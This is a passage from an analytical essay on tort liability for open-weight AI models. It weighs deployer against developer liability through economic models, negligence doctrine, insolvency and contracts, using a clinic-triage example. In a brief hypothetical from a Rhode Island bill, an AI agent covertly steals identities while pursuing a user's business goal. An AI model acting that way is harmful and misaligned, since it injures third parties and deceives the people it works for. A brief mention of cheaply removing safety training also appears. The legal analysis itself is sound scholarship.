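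*Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study for the Parliament's legal affairs committee, also recommends making one operator strictly liable for a high-risk system, but mainly so that injured people are compensated. When several organisations have handled a model, the patient could spend years trying to prove whose mistake caused his injury. Under Bertolini's proposal, he would claim from the organisation that controls the system and profits from it. That organisation could insure itself and recover part of the cost from the others. With an open-weight model, the licence's disclaimer and the developer's location could make it difficult to recover money from the developer.

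Bertolini doubts that liability prevents accidents. The study finds no evidence that the EU's product liability rules led companies to invest more in safety, and it attributes more influence to safety regulation and reputation. The economic argument for deployer liability assumes that firms do respond to liability. If Bertolini is right, the choice of defendant matters a good deal for compensating injured patients but less for how many are injured.

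### A model of the deployer's choice

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) gives the most detailed version of the economic argument for deployer liability. Hallucinations are false outputs that an AI system presents as confidently as true ones. The paper is theoretical and contains no data on how firms behave, but it shows which assumptions the argument needs.

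The deployer (the "operator" in the paper) chooses between a safe activity and a risky one. The safe activity brings no gain and no harm. The risky activity brings the deployer a benefit *V*, but if circumstances are bad, which happens with probability *q*, it causes a larger harm *H* to someone else. The deployer may also suffer a reputational loss *d* when harm occurs. For the clinic, the safe activity is to see a patient today. The risky one is to leave him until tomorrow, which saves an urgent appointment but is dangerous if he is having a heart attack.

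Before choosing, the deployer can buy an AI system that gives a favourable or unfavourable signal about the risky activity. With probability *p*, the system's output is reliable and the signal is correct. Otherwise the signal is no better than a coin toss, though it may be right by luck. After a favourable signal, the probability of harm from the risky activity is

(1 − *p*)*q* / [(1 + *p*)(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*].

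The deployer can then pay *k* to check the output. The check exposes an unreliable output with probability *m* and never rejects a reliable one. If the check exposes a problem, the deployer discards the signal and has only the information it started with.

Before any of this, the developer sets a price for the system and chooses whether to spend money on making it more reliable. Everyone knows the technology's baseline reliability, *p*₀, but the deployer cannot see whether the developer has raised reliability above that level.

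De Chiara and colleagues focus on what they call high-risk activities, where *q*(*H* + *d*) is greater than *V*. With no further information, a deployer that had to pay for all the harm would avoid these activities.

### A worked example

Suppose the clinic receives 1,000 messages describing ambiguous symptoms, and one in five comes from a patient who needs urgent care. Leaving a patient until tomorrow saves the clinic 10, but causes harm of 100 if the case is urgent. These numbers keep the arithmetic simple, and real injuries would be rarer and cause much more harm. The example also leaves out reputation for now. Without the assistant, the clinic should see all 1,000 patients today, because the expected harm from leaving one until tomorrow is 20, which is more than the 10 saved.

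Now suppose the assistant's output is reliable 80% of the time. It marks 740 messages as routine, 20 of them from urgent patients, so the probability of harm after a routine label is about 2.7%. The expected harm is 2.7, well below the benefit of 10, so the assistant is worth using even if nobody checks it.

A nurse who catches half of the unreliable outputs can improve on this. When she catches one, the chance that the patient needs urgent care returns to one in five, so the clinic sees the patient today.

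| Messages marked routine | Number | Patients left until tomorrow, no check | Patients left until tomorrow, with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable output, patient can wait | 640 | 640 | 640 |
| Unreliable output, patient can wait | 80 | 80 | 40 |
| Unreliable output, patient is urgent | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Benefit to the clinic | | 7,400 | 6,900 |
| Harm to patients | | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Benefit minus harm, before the cost of checking | | 5,400 | 5,900 |

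The check adds 500 in total, or about 0.68 for each message marked routine. A clinic liable for the harm will pay the nurse to check these messages if each check costs less than 0.68.

If the developer is liable instead, the clinic considers only the row showing its own benefit, which would fall from 7,400 to 6,900 if it acted on the nurse's findings. The clinic would therefore ignore her findings, so the check is worth nothing to it. The core of the economic case for deployer liability is that the party that can check the output has no reason to do so unless it bears the harm.

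A clinic that isn't liable may still check if it fears bad publicity enough. If each check costs 0.5, the clinic will pay for it only when a delayed urgent case costs it at least 87 in damages, lost reputation or both. If the delayed case costs it 50 or less, the check has no value to the clinic. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which deployers that bear only part of the harm verify AI output too little. It also points out that one deployer's checks produce tools and safety knowledge that benefit others, which is another reason to expect too few checks.

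### Adoption under each rule

The liable clinic's best policy depends on how reliable the assistant is. If a check costs 0.5, the clinic does not use the assistant when reliability is below about 27%. Between 27% and 85%, it uses the assistant and has the nurse check routine labels. Above 85%, unreliable outputs are too rare to be worth looking for, so the clinic trusts the labels. Without the nurse, it would use the assistant only if reliability were at least about 38%. Being able to check therefore makes a liable deployer more willing to use an imperfect model.

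These choices are also best for the clinic and its patients taken together, because the clinic bears every cost and receives every benefit. De Chiara and colleagues prove more generally that a deployer that pays for all the harm makes efficient decisions about whether to adopt a model, check it and act on it, however reliable the model is.

Making the developer liable can increase use beyond the efficient level. Suppose the assistant's reliability is only 20%. It would mark 560 messages as routine, including 80 from urgent patients. The clinic would gain 5,600, while patients would lose 8,000. The clinic would still use the assistant if it owed patients nothing, but not if it were liable for their losses.

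In the model, the developer's price prevents this. A liable developer would expect to pay 8 in damages for each of the 1,000 messages, but the clinic would pay at most 5.6, so there would be no sale. The price can also block worthwhile uses. At a reliability of 30%, the developer would expect to owe 7 a message and the clinic would pay at most 5.9, so there would again be no sale unless the developer could improve the assistant cheaply. If the clinic were liable instead, it would use the same assistant with a nurse checking it, for a small net gain. Developer liability can thus lead to too much or too little adoption, depending on whether the developer can charge for the risk.

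In one case in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a liable provider recovers its costs by raising access fees. A developer that only posts weights charges no such fees, so it cannot recover its costs this way, and its only protection is not to release the model. Once a poor model is freely available, developer liability does nothing to stop a clinic from using it. For weights that are already public, the case for deployer liability is therefore stronger than the paper suggests.

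De Chiara and colleagues' other reason why developer liability might reduce adoption is unsound. They argue that when the developer is liable, a deployer with a reputation to protect may avoid AI if it expects to have little incentive to check the output. But a deployer that no longer pays damages could still use and check the AI exactly as a liable one would, and would save money. At the same price and reliability, it should therefore be at least as willing to adopt. The paper's conditions for this result also contradict each other, since they can all hold only if a check exposes more than 100% of unreliable outputs. The March 2026 draft by De Chiara and colleagues repeats the claim. The effect of the developer's price does not depend on this claim.

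### The developer's reason to improve the model

Deployer liability has a serious drawback in this model because the developer stops investing in accuracy. The clinic cannot see how much the developer has spent, so it would pay the same price for a careful developer's system as for a careless one's. The developer therefore saves its money. The clinic expects this and pays only for the baseline reliability that everyone knows about.

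In the worked example, raising reliability from 80% to 90% would halve the harm from unchecked use, from 2,000 to 1,000 per 1,000 messages. A developer would spend up to 1,000 on this if it were liable and nothing if it were not. Even a liable developer would invest too little, because better labels also save the clinic some unnecessary urgent appointments. The improvement is worth 1,300 in total but reduces the developer's damages by only 1,000.

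*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites the economist Steven Shavell's principle that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost. The principle does not determine who should be liable here, because the nurse's check and the developer's investment can both be worthwhile.

De Chiara and colleagues find that deployer liability can be the better rule only if checking is worth its cost and the model's baseline reliability is in the middle range, where a liable deployer would check. Below that range, nobody should use the model without improving it. Toward the top of the range, the benefit of checking shrinks, and developer liability becomes the better rule once the developer's investment is worth more than checking.

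In the paper's example, the benefit is 4, the harm is 20 and a check catches 80% of unreliable outputs. Deployers start using the AI at a baseline reliability of about 14% if they are liable, and about 23% if the developer is. Deployer liability remains the better rule until baseline reliability reaches about 65%. The exact figures mean little because they depend on an invented cost of improving accuracy. But the pattern suggests that the best rule could change as AI improves, with deployers liable while their checks are important and developers liable later.

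Checking the AI's work would probably stop being worthwhile at different times for different uses. In the clinic example, this happens when the AI is about 85% reliable. If delaying an urgent case caused harm of 1,000 instead of 100, checking would remain worthwhile up to about 99%. A firm that uses AI to draft routine letters could stop benefiting from checks years before a clinic does.

In the model, developer liability is always better for low-risk activities, defined as those that would be worthwhile even without AI. Leaving all the ambiguous messages until tomorrow would be low-risk in this sense if only one in twenty were urgent. The clinic would do so even if it discovered that a "routine" label was unreliable, so checking the label would be pointless under either rule. Developer liability would at least encourage the developer to make the AI model more accurate.

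### How well the model fits open weights

The developer in the paper's model sells one system at a price and makes hidden improvements to it. This describes the health-software firm in the clinic's case better than it describes an open-weight developer such as Alibaba. The firm charges a subscription, and its fine-tuning affects how well the assistant recognises a heart attack. The paper is therefore more informative about dividing liability between the clinic and the software firm, which are both deployers, than about whether Alibaba should be liable. Liability would give the software firm a reason to improve accuracy even if Alibaba owed nothing, although the firm could not repair every weakness in the original model.

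The objection about accuracy also holds only if deployers can't see the improvements. De Chiara and colleagues show that if deployers can observe the system's accuracy, making them liable is fully efficient, because they will pay more for a more accurate system and this gives the developer a reason to invest. Hay and Spier found much the same for ordinary products in 2005, provided users can pay the damages. Open weights make some aspects of accuracy easier to observe, since anyone can download a model, test it and publish the results.

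Rare failures are hard to observe. A model that makes a serious error once in 10,000 messages has about a 90% chance of passing a 1,000-message test without one. Developers also have less financial incentive to make a model accurate when they give away its weights, because good test results bring in money only from customers who pay for hosting or other products.

Developers have reasons to improve their models that the paper leaves out. It considers only one developer and suggests that future work could examine whether competition encourages investment in accuracy. Open-weight developers compete hard and have come within months of the best closed models, although the law seldom makes them pay for accidents. However, they compete most visibly on general test scores, and a higher score may do little for a patient with unusual symptoms. The paper also assumes that both parties can pay damages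 in full, but small deployers often cannot.

### Sharing liability or making it conditional

One way to preserve both incentives is to divide the damages. In the model, increasing the deployer's share improves checking but weakens the developer's investment, so the best division depends on which matters more. A compromise can still fail, as the clinic example shows. With an even split and no reputational loss, a delayed urgent case costs the clinic 50, which makes the check worth nothing to it. The clinic therefore doesn't hire the nurse, just as it wouldn't if the developer paid all the damages.

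De Chiara and colleagues also consider a rule that makes the developer liable if the deployer checked the output, and the deployer liable otherwise. This gives the clinic a strong reason to check and leaves the developer some reason to invest. If the clinic can prove that it checked and what it found, at least one of the other rules they compare always does as well as deployer liability alone, or better.

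The rule works less well when a court can verify that a check took place but not what it found. Computer records can easily show that a nurse opened a message, but they are much less likely to show whether she noticed a problem. In the worked example, a clinic with no reputation to lose could pay the nurse 370 to check all 740 routine labels, ignore whatever she found and leave every patient until tomorrow. The developer would pay for all 20 injuries, and the clinic would keep 7,030, compared with 5,400 after damages if it didn't check at all.

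## The case for holding the developer liable as well

If only deployers are liable, the developer has little legal reason to make its model safer. Economists add that many deployers could not pay for the harm they might cause, so an injured person may go uncompensated. Several legal scholars argue that developers should be liable too, even when they give their weights away. Bryan Choi and David Atkinson object to special treatment for free or open releases. Ketan Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with some changes, as the main rule for developers, while Gabriel Weil thinks negligence would miss too many risks to third parties.

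The legal arguments draw on court decisions about food, drugs, cars and other products, and the economic argument comes from a theoretical model. None of these arguments is based on measurements of open-weight models.

### Whether giving a model away earns immunity

In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, Choi (2026) traces the idea that open-source developers should be immune from liability back to charitable immunity, an old doctrine that stopped injured people from suing charities. Most American states have since abandoned or restricted the doctrine, so a charity can usually be sued like any other employer if its van driver runs a red light and injures someone. Choi likewise concludes that the public benefits of free AI models, and the good intentions behind them, do not remove the developer's duty to take care.

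*Tainted Source Code* (Choi, 2025), an article on open-source software, compares donated code with donated food and blood. Judge-made law treated suppliers of contaminated food the same whether they sold it or gave it away. Legislatures later gave donors partial protection. A 1996 federal law protects people who donate food in good faith unless they intend harm or are grossly negligent, which means departing very far from reasonable care. Most states exempt blood banks from strict liability but still let patients sue for negligence. Choi would treat donated code similarly and says the principle extends to open-weight models. A developer would be liable for falling below the standards of a competent professional or, in a more lenient version, only for gross negligence. Sites that distribute code would also have duties, and purely academic publications would be exempt.

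Choi also thinks it is impractical to rely on companies to inspect all the open-source code they use. Choi cites an audit of 1,067 commercial codebases, 96% of which contained open-source code. One widely used component, the compression tool XZ Utils, had a single unpaid maintainer. Starting in 2021, someone using a false name gradually won the maintainer's trust and took over much of the project. In February 2024, that person added a hidden way into the computers that ran it. Another volunteer noticed by chance before the code had spread widely.

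The XZ case shows how little inspection users do, but it is an awkward argument for liability because the attacker was anonymous and the maintainer was a hobbyist. The threat of lawsuits might have made the maintainer more careful or ended the project. Large open-weight developers are better candidates for liability because they have paid staff, safety teams and, in many cases, other businesses to protect. The food comparison also fits them less well than it fits volunteers, because a company such as Alibaba releases models partly for profit.

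*Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (Atkinson, 2025) argues for holding open-source generative AI to the same legal and ethical standards as proprietary systems. It makes one narrow exception, a safe harbour that would protect genuine non-commercial research from liability if it met stated conditions. The article mainly disputes the claim that open models deserve exemptions because they weaken the largest AI companies, widen access and speed up innovation. Atkinson, a former in-house lawyer at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that releases open models, finds little evidence that such models benefit society more than proprietary ones do.

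Much of Atkinson's legal argument concerns copyright, privacy and breach of contract, where the developer's own conduct while gathering data may be unlawful. Openness should not excuse such conduct. In an accident at a clinic, however, the developer's conduct is only one of several possible causes. A lack of evidence that open models do more good is also a reason not to favour them, but it does not help a court decide how much testing the developer should have done.

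The research safe harbour would protect developers based on their purpose, but a software firm can download a research model as easily as a commercial one. If the firm then went bankrupt, an injured patient might have nobody to sue.

### What negligence would require of a developer

Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that developers should be liable and mainly favors negligence as the rule for general-purpose models, partly because it covers more kinds of conduct than product liability does. Product liability arguably covers an open release that promotes the developer's other business, but it almost certainly doesn't cover one with no commercial motive. Under negligence, the developer has a duty to take reasonable care in both cases, unless a court makes an exception on policy grounds.

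Courts could stretch product liability to cover non-commercial releases, but Ramakrishnan points out that product liability applies to everyone in the chain of distribution. If a laboratory's free release counted as distribution, a hobbyist's free app built on it might count too, and the hobbyist could be liable for a defect that only the laboratory had a realistic chance of finding.

A court deciding negligence can also consider benefits to people other than the developer, which matters for open weights because the developer collects so little of the value. Suppose a carefully tested model would bring its users $100 million and its developer $5 million in hosting income, while causing $20 million in expected harm. Releasing it would be worthwhile, but under strict liability the developer would expect to lose $15 million and would keep the weights private. Under negligence, it could release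 them and owe nothing if it had taken reasonable care.

Weil's objection is clearer if the same model would bring users only $8 million, so that its total benefit, $13 million, is less than the harm. A strictly liable developer would not release it, but a developer liable only for negligence might, if courts considered only how well it had tested the model and not whether it should have released it. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, expects courts to do this. When a driver hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been safer than an SUV. Weil predicts that in AI cases they will ask whether a company used established safety methods, but not whether it was reasonable to build such a system given how little anyone knew about controlling it.

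The people most exposed to this gap are third parties. A clinic that dislikes its triage software can buy another product, so the supplier has some commercial reason to improve it. The patient can change clinics, but he may not know that software sorted his message. The pedestrian in front of a delivery robot is not a customer of anyone involved. Weil argues that strict liability would make companies count harm to third parties as a cost, even while experts disagree about how dangerous AI is, since companies pay only for injuries that occur.

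Ramakrishnan replies that courts do treat a decision to release something as negligent. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it markets a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also looked for AI developers who had answered a lawsuit over a model's dangerous behaviour by saying that nobody could have predicted or prevented it, and found none. The developers instead claimed to have taken reasonable precautions, which is what courts assess in a negligence case.

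This disagreement matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones. The developer of a closed model makes hundreds of decisions after launch about monitoring, updates and suspending customers, and a court can examine each of them. The developer of an open-weight model makes most of its important decisions before it posts the files. Negligence covers most of those decisions if courts will consider whether the developer should have posted the files at all, but Weil's criticism is strong if they will not. *Lance* supports Ramakrishnan's position, but a drug that nobody should take is an extreme case. Few open-weight models are useless to everyone, so a court would have to weigh benefits and risks that are both large and scattered, and judges may prefer to leave that to legislators.

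The two also disagree about proof. If a developer skipped a test and its model later caused harm, a claimant suing for negligence must show that the test would have prevented the harm, which is hard to do with a system that nobody fully understands. Ramakrishnan says that courts often relax this requirement when the carelessness is clear and made that kind of accident more likely. Ramakrishnan also wants courts to adopt a "behavioral malfunction" rule. If a model did something plainly wrong, such as encouraging a user's suicide, the claimant could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness.

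The triage patient might not benefit from that rule. Ramakrishnan distinguishes a medical chatbot that invents facts from one that suggests a plausible but wrong diagnosis, and would not make the developer automatically liable for the second. Jaw pain and tiredness are known but less typical signs of a heart attack. The software firm could argue that marking them as routine was a mistake a competent person might make, and the patient would then need evidence about how the firm or the developer had tested the model.

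Strict liability would spare him that search, but it could also make open release more attractive, because victims may never be able to prove which open-weight model a criminal used. When someone misuses a closed model, the provider may have records that link the model to the crime. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer afraid of lawsuits therefore has a reason to choose open release, the riskier form. A negligence rule does not remove this incentive, but unlike strict liability, it penalizes developers who choose open release without a good reason.

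Both rules have a drawback that Ramakrishnan considers serious. A developer that investigates its model's dangers creates documents that a claimant's lawyer can use against the developer. This problem is worse for open-weight models because deployers depend on what developers publish. If liability made Alibaba's test reports shorter, the software firm would know even less about Qwen. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability cannot replace regulation that requires developers to look for dangers before release.

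### When the deployer cannot pay

Another argument for developer liability is that deployers may be unable to pay for all the harm they cause. The economists Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier analysed this problem for ordinary products in a theoretical paper, *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (2005). Their case for making only users liable assumes that users can see how safe a product is and can pay for all the harm they cause. If users cannot pay in full but are otherwise alike, they conclude that the best rule is for users to pay what they can and the manufacturer to pay the rest. This is roughly the reverse of the AI LEAD Act, under which a deployer can owe the damages when the developer cannot pay.

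Suppose a start-up with $1 million in assets deploys an AI agent that has a 1% chance of causing $50 million in harm. The start-up could halve that chance by spending $100,000 on safeguards.

| | Without safeguards | With safeguards | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm | 1% | 0.5% | |
| Expected harm to others | $500,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Start-up's expected payment | $10,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
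| Expected shortfall | $490,000 | $245,000 | $245,000 |

The safeguards are worth $250,000 and cost $100,000, so the start-up should buy them. But they save the start-up only $5,000, because it cannot lose more than it has.

Changing the rule from strict liability to negligence would lead some richer firms to buy the safeguards, but not this start-up. If courts treat the safeguards as reasonable care, a firm that has them owes nothing. Buying them would then save the start-up its whole expected payment of $10,000, which is still far less than the safeguards cost. In this example, the safeguards are worth buying only for a firm with more than $20 million in assets under strict liability, or more than $10 million under negligence.

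Ramakrishnan uses the same reasoning to argue for holding the largest developers liable for negligence, since they too could cause more harm than they can pay for. In one illustration, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. A basic safety programme costs $10 million and leaves a 1% risk of catastrophe, an advanced one costs $50 million and leaves 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and leaves 0.1%. Ramakrishnan says negligence liability gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the advanced or comprehensive programme.

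The figures support only half of this claim. Under strict liability, the basic programme costs the developer $60 million ($10 million for safety and $50 million in expected losses) and the advanced programme costs $75 million, so the developer chooses the basic one. Under negligence, the advanced programme costs only $50 million if courts accept it as reasonable care, so the developer adopts it. The comprehensive programme would cost $200 million even if it removed all liability, so the developer would not choose it on financial grounds under either rule. Yet moving from the advanced programme to the comprehensive one would prevent $800 million in expected harm for an extra $150 million.

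A developer that must cover the start-up's shortfall has a financial reason to reduce the risk, and it may be able to do so. If the developer expects to pay $490,000 for this customer, it gains $245,000 when the customer adopts the safeguards. A company that sells access to a closed model could build the safeguards into its service, offer a discount to customers that use them, or refuse customers without insurance. It could also raise its price to cover the remaining risk, so that firms whose projects do more harm than good would stop buying.

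An open-weight developer can do less. It can make the model itself safer, warn users and write conditions into the licence, but it cannot check whether a start-up in another country follows those conditions. It also cannot raise its price to cover the cost of liability, because it gives the model away.

The effect on the model's own safety could still be considerable. Suppose 100 firms face the same risk as the start-up. Ten have $1 million each, and the rest can pay any damages in full. The developer could improve the weights to halve the risk for all of them, preventing $25 million in expected harm. If only deployers are liable and the model is free, the developer saves no damages by making the improvement. If it must cover the ten poor firms' shortfalls, it saves $2.45 million. That saving would justify the improvement if it cost less than $2.45 million, but not if it cost $10 million,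 even though that is still less than the harm prevented. Competition for users might provide some of the missing incentive.

Hay and Spier found limits to their rule even for products with a price. When users differ in wealth, making the manufacturer cover the shortfall distorts how safe it makes the product. When the users who value the product most are unusually likely or unlikely to cause harm, the rule distorts how much the manufacturer sells. In either case, making only users liable may be better. Deployers of open-weight models range in wealth from hobbyists to banks, so the case for holding the developer liable does not fully apply to them. The rule also works only if the developer can pay. A university laboratory may have no more money for damages than the start-up, and a foreign company may be beyond the reach of the courts.

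### Character.AI's bankruptcy

The chatbot company Character.AI is a real example of a defendant that ran out of money. It was once worth more than $1 billion and faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (October 2026). In January 2026, the parties agreed to settle five cases from Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York, including *Garcia*, whose defendants also included Google and the company's two founders. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy nine months later.

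In early December, a buyer won the company's platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval, according to Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). American bankruptcy law generally puts lenders with collateral and the costs of the bankruptcy ahead of people with ordinary injury claims, who share what remains. Insurance can add to what they receive, but even the whole $32 million would not have covered the single $50 million injury in the start-up example.

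Bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against the bankrupt company but not against its co-defendants, so a family with an unsettled claim would have good reason to pursue Google. Patients with failed jaw implants similarly sued DuPont, a solvent company that had supplied a material to the bankrupt manufacturer.

Character.AI is not a clear example of a failed open-weight deployer, because it was both developer and deployer when the teenager in *Garcia* died in February 2024. Its chatbots then ran on models it had trained itself. In August 2024 it announced that it would make more use of other companies' models, some of which may have been open-weight, but the best-known claim arose from events before that.

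The claim against Google also depended on its alleged part in building the product, which went well beyond publishing a model. If Character.AI had simply downloaded Alibaba's Qwen, the families would have had a weaker case against Alibaba than they had against Google. The bankruptcy is good evidence that a deployer can become unable to pay within months of settling serious claims, but much weaker evidence that the law would let claimants turn to an open-weight developer instead.

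### Versions that the developer never saw

The most common objection to developer liability is that a developer cannot foresee or control what others do to its weights. The AI researcher Andrew Ng has argued that liability should apply only to specific applications, not to the underlying models. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) agree that a developer is unlikely to predict or address the risks of every modification, though their paper, *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, is about regulation in the EU and Britain rather than damages.

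Ramakrishnan accepts part of the objection. Suppose a developer gives its weights to a university, which carelessly fine-tunes them to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient receives a wrong diagnosis. The university may be liable, but Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would make the developer pay unless the developer had reason to distrust the university. Courts have been similarly reluctant to hold the makers of sound components liable for defects in other companies' finished products, partly because nobody can insure against every use of a part. A general-purpose model has more possible uses than almost any component.

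But a developer can foresee a type of modification without foreseeing each example. Williams and colleagues cite research in which people removed models' safety training at low cost while keeping most of their abilities. Other researchers found that fine-tuning on harmless, widely used data could weaken safeguards by accident. A developer that publishes weights today should therefore expect someone to remove the safeguards, and should judge the release by what the model can do without them. This argument is strong for a model that could help to build a weapon, but weak for a triage assistant that misses heart attacks because the software firm's notes came mostly from younger patients.

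The second reply is that negligence concerns what the developer did before release, when it had full control of the model. It could have hired people to try to fine-tune the model for harmful purposes, given the weights to a few trusted organisations first, published the weaknesses it found, or offered the model only through its own service. One developer's test can also replace many tests by deployers. If 1,000 software firms would each spend $20,000 to discover the same weakness, a developer that finds and publishes it could save them $20 million.

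Such care has limits. Ramakrishnan notes that a model's abilities sometimes become clear only after release, when many more people experiment with it, and that researchers have not yet produced safeguards that reliably survive fine-tuning. For some dangers, the only effective precaution may be to withhold the weights. The developer's liability would then depend on whether courts would call the release itself unreasonable, the point on which Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree.

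Open weights do make it easier to settle one part of the dispute, which is whether the error came from the original model. The patient's experts can compare that model with the fine-tuned version, as a fine-tuning company might in its own defence, provided the court makes the software firm hand over its version and settings. If the original also marks the message as routine, the patient has some evidence against the developer. If it marks the message as an emergency, the fine-tuning or the surrounding software is more likely to be the cause. One message proves little, since a model can give different answers to the same question, but experts could repeat the test with hundreds of similar messages. With a closed model, they would need the provider's help, and the provider might have retired that version.

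Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, that deals directly with modified models. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to start a profitable online business, and the agent secretly steals people's identities. If neither the user nor a company that modified the model intended the theft or could reasonably have foreseen it, the model's developer would have to pay, provided the same conduct by a human would be grounds for a lawsuit. The victim would not need to prove that the developer had been careless. Weil's principle is that someone should be liable when an AI system wrongfully harms an innocent person.

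As Weil describes it, the bill would not always achieve this. A software firm can surely foresee that a triage assistant will sometimes miss a heart attack. If the firm had taken reasonable care, a patient whose heart attack was missed would lose a negligence claim against it, and because the mistake was foreseeable, the bill would not make the developer liable either. The bill would also not help the start-up's victims if the start-up could have foreseen the harm but had no money. Hay and Spier's rule would make the developer pay in that case.

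## The case for limiting liability by contract or statute

Some critics of American tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, think it should play a smaller role for both AI developers and deployers. Dean Ball, a policy writer who later worked at the White House, made this case in February 2025 in a two-part essay, *How Should AI Liability Work?*, in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. He wanted companies to divide most risks among themselves by contract. The law professor Eugene Volokh has the narrower worry that lawsuits could leave all but the richest AI companies without insurance.

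### Why software has mostly escaped liability

For most of American history, buyers and sellers largely decided by contract who would pay for accidents. In the mid-20th century, judges and scholars moved more of the cost onto manufacturers, hoping to make products safer. In *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Company* (1964), California's highest court held a car dealer strictly liable for a defective car even though the dealer's sales contract limited its liability.

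Software largely escaped this change. Ball says this is because most tort law deals with physical harm, which is hard to trace to an intangible product, and because lawyers have struggled to say what a careful programmer would have done. Courts still tend to enforce disclaimers in software contracts, though they threw out similar ones for physical goods.

This protection was never strong in a case like the triage patient's, because the patient was physically injured and had signed no software contract. Ball expects the protection to weaken and cites, among other examples, a lawsuit over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged reckless driving. Ball says Snap was found liable, but the federal appeals court decided only that the lawsuit could proceed despite Section 230, which protects websites from liability for what their users post.

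Ball also corrected the first essay's account of strict liability. Under the *Restatement (Third)*, courts judge a product's design by weighing its risks against its benefits, which is closer to negligence than to strict liability. This matters for AI because every copy of a model's weights is identical, so a flaw is almost always a design flaw. In states that follow the *Restatement*, a developer could defend itself by showing that no reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm.

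### The liability limits that Ball credits

Ball argues that innovative technologies have often had limited liability, and lists COVID vaccines, SpaceX's rocket launches, cell towers and the internet. The laws behind these protections, which Ball calls "waivers", differ a good deal. COVID vaccine makers are immune from liability except for wilful misconduct, and a federal fund compensates some injured people. Congress stopped local governments from rejecting cell towers over radio emissions that meet federal limits, but this is not a general immunity from lawsuits.

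Rocket launches are the most useful example for AI. The companies involved in a launch must agree not to sue one another, but an injured bystander can still sue. The launch company must carry insurance or set aside money for such claims, and the government may cover part of any claims above that amount. Limits on liability often come with some substitute. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds that Congress does not usually override state law on emerging technology without a federal replacement.

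Ball's list is weak evidence that the limits caused the innovation, because it leaves out technologies that succeeded without them. Studies of what happened to supply when Congress limited liability for vaccines and small aircraft are a better test.

### Contracts and the people outside them

Ball's most ambitious idea is to let AI systems negotiate a contract for each commercial use of an AI agent. A developer might accept more of the risk for a florist than for a hospital. Legislators could set minimum terms, and developers that took part would publish basic information about their models and be shielded from tort claims. Ball acknowledges that the scheme would need a statute and would not suit catastrophes such as an accidental pandemic.

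A contract could solve the earlier problem of the safety test that costs the developer $1 and saves the clinic $5 in damages. If the clinic pays $3 more for a tested model, each side gains $2, and no court has to decide how much testing is reasonable. But the clinic will only agree to this if it would otherwise owe those damages. If the harm falls on a third party who cannot sue, the test saves neither company money, so neither will pay for it.

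A reader called Cullen raised this problem in the comments on Hyperdimensional. Bystanders have not agreed to any terms, and leaving them with the loss is as much a policy choice as making a careless developer pay. It also puts the cost on people who could have done little to prevent the accident.

Ball replied that AI safety advocates focus too much on bystanders, whose injuries may be relatively rare, and that contracts can help with some of those injuries. The first point is unconvincing, because Ball gives no figures and rare injuries still need a rule. The second is stronger, because two companies can use their contract to provide money for an injured bystander, even though they cannot sign away the bystander's right to sue.

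The best version of this reply would keep the deployer liable to third parties, require it to carry insurance, and let it negotiate with the developer over who bears the cost. Injured third parties could then claim compensation from the deployer, which would have a reason to demand a safer model. This is close to the rule for rocket launches. It is also a form of deployer liability, and a legislature would have to set the minimum insurance because neither company gains from giving third parties more generous coverage.

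### What an open licence leaves out

The contract argument applies poorly to open-weight models. A clinic that downloads Qwen accepts a standard disclaimer without negotiating or paying, so it has no chance to offer Alibaba $3 for a better test. A thousand clinics might want the same test, but each would prefer that another clinic paid for it. Careful developers also get no higher price than careless ones, since both give their models away, even if the free download could be seen as compensation for the missing warranty.

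The disclaimer gives the developer cheap protection against claims from people who download the model. A small deployer gets a free model but keeps the risk, unless a host or software supplier sells it an indemnity. The patient can still sue, but may be worse off because the developer has less reason to make the model safe.

### Insurance and the richest companies

In *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, a 2023 post on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh argued that lawsuits over false statements AI systems make about real people might make it impossible for AI companies to get insurance. Once a few strong claims succeed, weaker ones will follow, and each is expensive to defend even if the company wins. Juries may wrongly conclude that a safer design was feasible, and courts may stretch early rulings. The richest companies could pay claims from their own funds,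 but new competitors might stay out of the market.

In a similar earlier case, malpractice insurance rates rose 30% a year between the late 1970s and early 1980s, according to Ball, and some towns could not get insurance at all. Liability was probably not the only cause, since falling interest rates in the 1980s reduced what insurers earned by investing premiums. Henson (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Judicial Evolution, and Insurance* that injuries from AI-driven platforms are exposing gaps in today's insurance too.

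Alibaba and Meta could pay most claims over their open-weight models themselves, but a university laboratory that releases a model could not, and it has no sales from which to pay insurance premiums. If a small clinic's insurer excluded AI mistakes, the clinic might be unable to pay claims, and injured patients might go uncompensated.

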